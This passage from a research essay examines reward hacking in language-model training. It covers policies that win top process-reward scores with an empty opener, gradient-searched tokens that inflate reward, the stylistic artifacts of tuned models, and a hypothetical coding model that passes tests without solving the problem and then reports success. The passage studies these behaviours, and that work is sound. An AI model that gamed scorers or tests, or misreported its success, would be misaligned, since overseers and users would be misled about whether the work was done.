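With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in that year's competition. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then, the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is almost the same opener that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge, although the Qwen model scored steps and had no reference answer.

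The opener worked because of how the researchers combined the step scores. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response. Adding a step can lower that reward but never raise it. A careful solution with ten steps scored from 0.90 to 0.99 earns 0.90, whereas one sentence with no mathematical claim can earn 1.0. Some reward for progress toward a solution would remove this advantage.

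The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, and its score for the last step served as the reward. The policy trained against it wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, keeping the mathematics the same, to find out how much of the reward depended on style.

| Solutions | Average reward |
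|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of this, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style, but they did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so the rephrasing itself may have caused some of the drop. The rest of the increase may not reflect better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

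The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it might not have learned much even from an accurate process reward model. The high rewards were still errors, because nearly all the solutions were wrong.

For the deliberate search, the researchers used gradients to find tokens that would raise the reward when added to eight flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork model's average reward rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the reward for eight flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", which are common in real proofs. The reward from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose much less, from 0.287 to at most 0.352.

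The search failed against the Qwen model. Even the best added tokens lowered its average reward from 0.658 to 0.437, yet ordinary training had raised the same model's reward to 1.0. The search could only add text to the flawed solution, so the mistakes remained and kept the minimum low, whereas the policy could leave out the solution altogether.

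## Whether the artifacts have human precedents

Text that looks alien can still have human sources. The slang in the garbled Reddit summaries comes from real forums, and the translation that scored well against any reference was close to an ordinary hotel review. Researchers can check for a precedent by computing how probable an artifact was under the base model, counting how often people write it, or comparing a model before and after preference training.

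### What each test can miss

A base model gives every string some probability, and long strings always have a low one, so surprisal per token is a more useful measure. The garbled summaries had an average surprisal of at least 250 nats, or 5 nats per token if they were about 50 tokens long. This falls between the 2 nats per token assumed earlier for ordinary text and the 10.8 nats (log 50,000) for tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

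An artifact's probability depends on the prompt. The reassurance that someone is "valid, valued, and cared for" is improbable after a request for help with a crime, but much less so in a forum thread about grief. A researcher who computes the probability only in the context where the artifact appeared will mistake a pattern that people use elsewhere for one without human precedent.

A base model is also an imperfect substitute for human writers. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found that the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated it 308 times. Recent base models may also imitate chatbots, because chatbot output is common on the web.

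Counting an artifact in human text does not rely on the base model, but a count of zero does not show that people never write it. If a phrase occurs at a rate of r per word, the chance of finding none in N words is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is 3. A phrase that is missing from a corpus of 10 million words may therefore occur up to 0.3 times per million words. The corpus also has to match the genre of the model's output. Suppose people write "shimmered" once per million words in general and 20 times per million in fiction. A model that writes it 200 times per million words in its stories exceeds the general rate by a factor of 200, but the fiction rate by only a factor of 10.

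Comparing a model before and after preference training comes closest to identifying an artifact's cause. But developers often release only the base model and the finished chatbot, which are separated by several kinds of training. Even comparing copies from every stage can mislead. In the goblin case, a reward in an earlier model's training produced the habit, but a researcher comparing the next model's stages would have seen it first appear during supervised fine-tuning.

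### How far tuned models depart from human writing

Reinhart and colleagues started from 12,000 human texts in six genres, including academic writing, fiction and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the model's text with the human author's next 500 words, using 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while the versions tuned to follow instructions departed much further from those rates. GPT-4o, which has no public base version, used present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did. Simple statistical classifiers could tell the tuned models' text from human text more than 90% of the time, but could do so only about 75% of the time for base Llama.

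Vocabulary showed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are ordinary in fiction but stand out in newspapers or academic prose. Overusing them in a story therefore exaggerates a human habit, while using them in a news report carries that habit into the wrong genre.

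Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, made a similar comparison by directly measuring overlap with human text. They gave base and tuned models the same human-written openings in five genres and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these runs. For example, if the text is "the cat sat down" and the longest matches in the collection are "the cat sat" and "sat down", the lengths are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the average is 2.

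In all five genres, the human continuations overlapped most with the collection, followed by those from the base models and then those from the tuned models. Some of the gap between human and model text is probably due to the collection including text from the same sources as the human examples. That can't explain why the tuned models' text overlapped less than the base models', although a base model that reproduces its training data would also have high overlap.

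Detection software showed a larger difference. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as AI-generated but only 9.2% of the base models'. If such detectors are trained mainly on chatbot output, they detect chatbot style, and the low rate for base models doesn't show that those models write like humans in other respects.

Anand and colleagues also looked for the style in the models' activations. They computed the difference between the average activations of the base and tuned versions, then removed the component along that direction while the tuned model wrote. For 8 of 11 tuned models, this reduced the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points. In these models, a single direction estimated from only 25 examples apparently accounts for much of the recognizable style across all five genres. In two other models, removing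 the direction lowered the share by less than 6 points, so this doesn't hold for every training recipe.

The largest ratios come from fiction. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts from Gemma 3 12B, a tuned model from Google. The model used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", with small words removed, was 1,192 times as common as in human text. Across the models they tested, the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was at most 6.3 times as common as in human text.

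The figure for "Elara" overstates the difference, because Paech and colleagues compared single words with general usage rather than with stories. For phrases, they used a fairer comparison, Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. When they blocked thousands of the overused patterns during generation, an AI judge rated the writing higher. The study compared only tuned models with people, so it measured the overuse but did not identify its source.

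Newer models still have distinctive styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted reviews by people and by six models on a map that places similar texts close together. Each model formed its own cluster, and GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among those farther from the human cluster. Distances between clusters on this kind of map are unreliable, so the separation into clusters is the more reliable result.

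### Evidence that base models already have the habits

Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about tuning in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. He measured how often 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", appear in the output of base and tuned models, then divided each rate by the feature's rate in human-written training text. Four pairs of models allow a direct comparison.

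| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that preference training neither creates nor worsens the distortion. The data don't support so strong a claim. Three of the four tuned models had a higher average than their base versions, and the 24 ratios vary so widely that even a thirteenfold increase wasn't statistically significant.

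The exception depends heavily on the phrase "delve into", which base Llama 3.1 8B used about 178 times as often as the human baseline. That phrase alone accounts for about 7.4 of the model's average of 12.4. Mahapatra attributes this to prompts that ask for an explanation, which elicit formal prose where such phrases are common. Chatbot text in the pretraining data could have the same effect. Pythia, whose training data predate ChatGPT, had the lowest average in the study, 1.1, but it was also the smallest model, and Mahapatra compared it with its own training data.

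Formatting can come from pretraining too. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version produced 28 pieces of Markdown formatting and the tuned version produced 5. The paper argues that pretraining on text full of Markdown creates a tendency that later training can strengthen or suppress. The sample is small, but the result suggests that bold headings don't always come from preference training.

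Chatbot text in their training data doesn't seem to have pulled base models' overall style far from human writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human texts in English. An older base model, davinci-002, which the paper describes as the last one in the comparison without synthetic training data, also did well. Base models could still have picked up a single phrase, such as "delve into", from chatbots.

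### Separating reinforcement learning from supervised tuning

Most of this research can't show which stage of training changed the style. Reinhart and colleagues say they can't because Meta and OpenAI have not published the details of their tuning. Anand and colleagues' main comparison treats everything after pretraining as one step. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) has the added problem that it compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so any difference could come from the tuning or from the newer generation's data and design.

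The Llama experiment by Juzek and Ward had the same limitation, but it shows that two of the tests can agree. When continuing medical abstracts, the tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did. It also used 813 of these significantly more than the human authors had in the same abstracts. For this genre, at least, the base model was a good substitute for human writing.

A few developers publish a copy of their model after every stage of training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such copies to study how readily models agree with a user's stated opinion. Agreement rose after pretraining in all four training pipelines. The sharpest increase came with DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the study's measure went from +19 to +42. This ties the increase to training on comparisons but not to reinforcement learning, which DPO does not use.

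*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces two parts of sycophancy to different stages of training. In five model families, the base models already treated a claim in the prompt as evidence and weighted it according to who made it. After later training, the models still did this, and they also gave up a stated answer when the user objected. People do both, so sycophancy has a clear human precedent even though part of it appears only after pretraining.

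### Grading the artifacts

The table applies the three grades to the main artifacts. The rates of lists, farewells and favourite words come from measurements, but the choice of the closest human parallel is a judgement.

| Artifact | Closest human parallel | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | A student stretching an essay to the required length | Amplified |
| The same criticism repeated word for word | Copied-and-pasted spam | Misplaced |
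| Stock apologies and disclaimers | Official letters that qualify every statement | Amplified |
| Refusal and comfort after a harmless question | A crisis line's script | Misplaced |
| "Bye!" in mid-conversation | The end of a customer-service call | Misplaced |
| Bold type and lists | Slide decks | Amplified in instructions, misplaced in a letter |
| "Delve", "tapestry" and goblins | Academic prose, literary fiction and fantasy | Amplified in those genres, misplaced elsewhere |
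| A wedding in every story | Romantic comedy | Amplified |
| "Conduct" in unsuitable sentences | Keyword stuffing on web pages | Misplaced |
| Two-token summaries | Index entries | Misplaced |
| An opener with no answer | An exam script with a heading and nothing below it | Misplaced |
| One hotel review for every sentence | Hotel reviews | Misplaced |
| Garbled summaries | Reddit slang and requests for advice | Misplaced parts in an unprecedented whole |
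| Gibberish that outscores GPT-5 | None | Unprecedented |

The garbled summaries are the hardest artifacts to classify. Their parts are familiar, since people on Reddit write "pls halp" and "28yo dude" and complain about landlords. But familiar parts aren't enough for a precedent, because every new sentence recombines old parts. The summaries also share a rigid template, and nobody has a reason to summarize hundreds of different posts that way. Although the slang came from human text, the template took shape as training raised the reward model's score.

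The gibberish has no human counterpart, but it came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary training, so the garbled summaries are a better test of the inheritance claim.

Keyword stuffing is the most instructive parallel. Website owners used to repeat popular search terms, sometimes in nonsensical sentences, because search engines ranked pages partly by the words on them. They were optimizing text against an automatic score, much as a policy does. A model may have learned keyword stuffing from such pages during pretraining, or it may have developed it independently because it was also optimized against an automatic score.

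A program can rediscover human practices without imitating people. Dharna and colleagues recount that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, found the corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for openings of its own. So when an artifact has a human parallel, the model may have inherited it from human writing, but the parallel doesn't prove that it did.

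### Inheritance through the raters

An artifact can also come from what people like to read. People supply the comparisons that train the reward model, so a policy may learn their preferences as readers even where they don't write that way themselves. For example, few people answer a casual question with bold headings, but many may choose an answer that has them.

This explanation works well for lists, which people and reward models favoured about equally, but less well for jargon. If the 54.4% win rate for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found reflects a real human preference, it justifies a bonus of only log(54.4/45.6), or 0.18 points, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. People may even prefer text without the word "nuanced", since Juzek and Ward's raters chose abstracts containing it slightly less than half the time.

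Other artifacts do not come from human preferences. The experts who annotated translations marked most ellipses as free of errors, but this did not mean they wanted more ellipses. Nobody had given a hotel review a high rating as a translation of a news report. Labelers did judge the garbled summaries, and they disliked them.

Part of a feature's effect on the score is justified by raters' choices in that context, and the rest is the reward model's error. Only the justified part is taste inherited from the raters. Developers could estimate it by showing raters the feature where the policy puts it. They would also have to show many responses together so that raters could judge the repetition.

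The fact that people designed the reward doesn't establish that every artifact was inherited from them, because the claim under discussion is about the source of the behaviour, not the source of the goal. If a human source for the goal were enough, AlphaGo's moves would count as inherited from whoever wrote the rules of Go.

### Selection and discovery

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives one basis for the inheritance view. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. In his example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash reinforces its routines for recognizing, seeking and putting away trash. His argument is about reinforcement learning in general, but for a language model it implies that reward can at first strengthen only the computations that pretraining built.

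*The persona selection model* explicitly links the assistant's behavior to human text. It predicts that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response, and supports this with research on the models' internals. For example, features that respond to flattery in ordinary human documents also make the assistant flatter users when researchers artificially activate them.

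The goblins fit this account well. Rewarding the manner of a playful mentor strengthened a character who talks about goblins, and that character then appeared in other conversations. Flattery, comfort and cheerful farewells also suit a recognizable kind of person. Translating every sentence as a hotel review is much harder to attribute to a particular sort of character.

The essay discusses behaviour that no person would show, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and attributes most such cases to limited ability. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better, and the mistake doesn't show that there is no character. This explanation works for arithmetic but poorly for overoptimization, because the policy that wrote "postponees" started out as a competent summarizer. A defender could reply that training damaged the model's portrayal of its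 character. That would keep the proposal consistent with the garbled text, but the proposal would no longer rule anything out.

The essay doesn't claim to give a complete account. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make AI systems less like personas. Overoptimized policies may be an early, small-scale example of this.

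Dharna and colleagues argue, on the other side, that reinforcement learning can find strategies without human precedent because it rewards whatever works. Their best-known example is Move 37, which AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players are taught to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver of DeepMind describes self-play learning as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another. The uses of "crucial" in the earlier example accumulate in the same way.

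Go favours discovery more than language training does. The rules determine exactly who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. AlphaGo Zero also had no penalty for departing from human play. Language-model training usually includes such a penalty, and the score becomes less reliable as the text becomes stranger. The Go results show that search can depart from human practice, but not how often it does so in a language model.

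For most artifacts in the table, selection from human material describes the source of the words well, but their placement less well. The translator learned the word "conduct" in pretraining, but the errors of one particular reward model probably led it to write that countries "conduct the evidence".

### Whether trained policies are maximizers

The artifacts also come up in arguments about whether reinforcement learning turns models into reward maximizers. "Reward maximizer" can mean a model whose outputs score about as high as any text could, or a model that pursues a high score as a goal. These are separate claims and need different evidence.

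The best evidence against maximization in the outputs is that ordinary text scores well below what other text can reach. The gibberish made with a shuffled vocabulary outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points on average, yet none of the ordinary training runs described here ended in such text. Even the garbled summaries, which came from one of the most heavily optimized policies in the literature, kept to the subject of each post.

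This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect optimizer may avoid gibberish under a KL penalty. Runs without a penalty are more informative. The translation experiment had no penalty, and its policy settled on a clumsy but readable review. Nobody knows whether a higher-scoring string existed, but a search by small steps would produce this result.

When the score has an upper limit, ordinary training can reach it. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the Qwen process reward model earned the full 1.0 with one plain sentence promising to solve the problem. So a maximal score requires neither strange text nor a sophisticated policy.

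Even a policy that scores far below the maximum can produce text that no person would write. Such text could begin to appear anywhere in the 26 points between GPT-5's answers and the gibberish. The garbled summaries developed through small steps, each scoring slightly higher than the last.

Turner's essay argues that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Others disagree. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

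An artifact seen during training can't settle this disagreement, because a model with a habit of writing "delve" and a model that writes "delve" in order to score well would produce the same text. They should differ where the reward doesn't apply, and the goblins allow that comparison. The suspect reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. One would expect this of a habit, whereas a model that was pursuing the reward and could tell when it applied would have had no reason to mention goblins in conversations without the instructions. The evidence is modest, since other rewards were active in those conversations and OpenAI did not design the comparison as a test of goals.

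### From verbal tics to strategies

Much of the interest in inherited exploits concerns longer strategies. For example, a coding model might find the file that tests its program, work out what the tests check, write code that passes without solving the problem, and report success. A model's overuse of a particular word probably isn't evidence about this kind of behaviour.

Training can find a verbal tic much more easily than a multi-step strategy, because every use of the tic raises the score a little. Suppose a strategy has four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and only the complete sequence earns a reward. That sequence will occur about once in 100 million attempts, and training cannot reinforce it until it does.

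Pretraining can remove this obstacle for the strategy. A model that has read accounts of programmers cheating a test may be likely to follow the first step with the rest. If the first step has a probability of 1 in 100 and each of the other three has a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence occurs about once in 137 attempts. Human precedent may therefore matter far more for strategies than for tics. Whether an artifact has a human precedent is only weak evidence of whether a model will invent a complicated exploit.

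The calculation changes if the scorer gives partial credit for each step, because training can then build the sequence one step at a time, even if no one has ever written it down. A learned reward model that scores a long record of actions might well give such credit, because locating the test file and reporting success both look like competent work.

*Countdown-Code* provides the closest evidence on strategies, reporting a rise in cheating by a coding model. The model already used the exploit in one out of 25 attempts before training, often enough for training to select it without the model having to discover anything new.
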